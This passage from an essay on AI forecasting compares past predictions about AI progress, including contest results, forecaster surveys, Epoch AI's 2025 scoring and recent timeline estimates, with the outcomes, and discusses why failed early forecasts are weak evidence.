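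The researchers' forecast for the Putnam, a contest for university students, was 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The researchers also did not expect machines to choose and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until about 2060. Machines have since proved some famous conjectures, though people had chosen these as worth proving. The researchers expected success with laundry too soon. Their errors in both directions fit Moravec's paradox.

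### Forecasts that came due after 2021

Professional forecasters also underestimated how fast language models would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several tests a year later. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. On multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition hard to fool.

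In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Knowledge of the field helped on these questions, although most of the experts were surprised too.

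Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with two other organisations to score 421 people who had made predictions for the end of that year:

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing problems in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
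| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group came close on most of the tests. Their cybersecurity forecast was 20 points too low, partly because many of them thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores. Revenue was their largest underestimate. The starting figure was out of date, but their forecast would still have been too low with the correct one, which was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected the companies' revenue to double or triple, and tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

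The respondents were not typical. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines that could do every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated how much money AI would make, though they overestimated how much the public would worry about it. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

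Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year forecasts as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A good record on one-year forecasts therefore isn't yet a reason to trust someone's long-range date. The same organisers opened a survey for 2026, which they can't score in full until the year ends.

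### Dates in late 2026

The 2023 survey's estimate of 2047 is now three years old and came before most of the progress described above. More recent estimates vary widely, but many are earlier than 2047.

Epoch AI cited Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example of someone with early dates. Lifland's median at the time was around 2031. Epoch AI's example of the opposite view was Ege Erdil, who had argued that AI would take several decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

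Patel had said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel announced a change of mind, and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Hanson's estimate, at the other extreme, is about 2150, but it was made after GPT-3 and before most of the systems that changed other people's minds.

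These dates cover different milestones. Automating all work would require robots, but matching the best experts might not. Even so, a forecast that AI will match the best experts in 2030 and a forecast of human-level AI in 2150 cannot both be nearly right.

### The forecasts people remember

Simon and Minsky made bold predictions that failed, and people have repeated them for sixty years. In 1963, Shannon doubted that machines would soon be smarter than people, and he expected no spectacular results from artificial neural networks for ten or twenty years unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He was right, but his prediction is much less famous because people find correct predictions of little progress less interesting.

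People can also misremember their own forecasts. McCarthy wrote in 1986 that he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. But according to Moravec, McCarthy set up his Stanford laboratory in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought." Muehlhauser, who found these remarks, suspects that McCarthy had once been about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky.

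People also remember sceptics' records selectively. Many accounts of Dreyfus repeat the story of his loss to Mac Hack, and some add a wrong prediction he never made, but few mention that he ranked the tasks well.

### Have the forecasts always been too early?

It is doubtful that people have always predicted AI too early. The most popular answer in 1972 was not too early, and researchers in 2016 expected several achievements years later than they happened. This weakens the common argument that people who predict AI soon are wrong because such predictions have always been too early.

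The record of failed forecasts also has a selection effect, because until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Suppose that ten people in 1972 each picked a different year, at ten-year intervals from 1980 to 2070, and that human-level AI arrives in 2030. In 2026, five of the ten have failed, all by being too early. Forecasters would therefore look as if they were always too optimistic, but the full count would be five too early, one right and four too late. The same five forecasts would have failed by 2026 whether human-level AI was four years away or a hundred.

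The failed predictions are a reason to distrust forecasts that rest on similar reasoning, such as the first-step fallacy. They are weaker evidence against a forecast based on measured progress across many kinds of work. A few men who knew one another and used similar methods made several of the most famous failed predictions, so the failures were not independent, and ten of them may amount to only two or three separate mistakes.

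More recently, some people have argued the opposite, that human-level AI will come sooner than forecasters expect because they underestimated AI in 2021 and 2022. But most of those surprises were on tests of language, mathematics and programming, where progress was unusually fast. Robots have improved more slowly than researchers expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still depend on radiologists ten years later.

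Forecasters can also correct a bias once they notice it. By 2025 the median forecast was too low on some tests, too high on another and almost exactly right on two. Moving every predicted date earlier because of the errors of 2022 may therefore correct for a mistake that forecasters no longer make.
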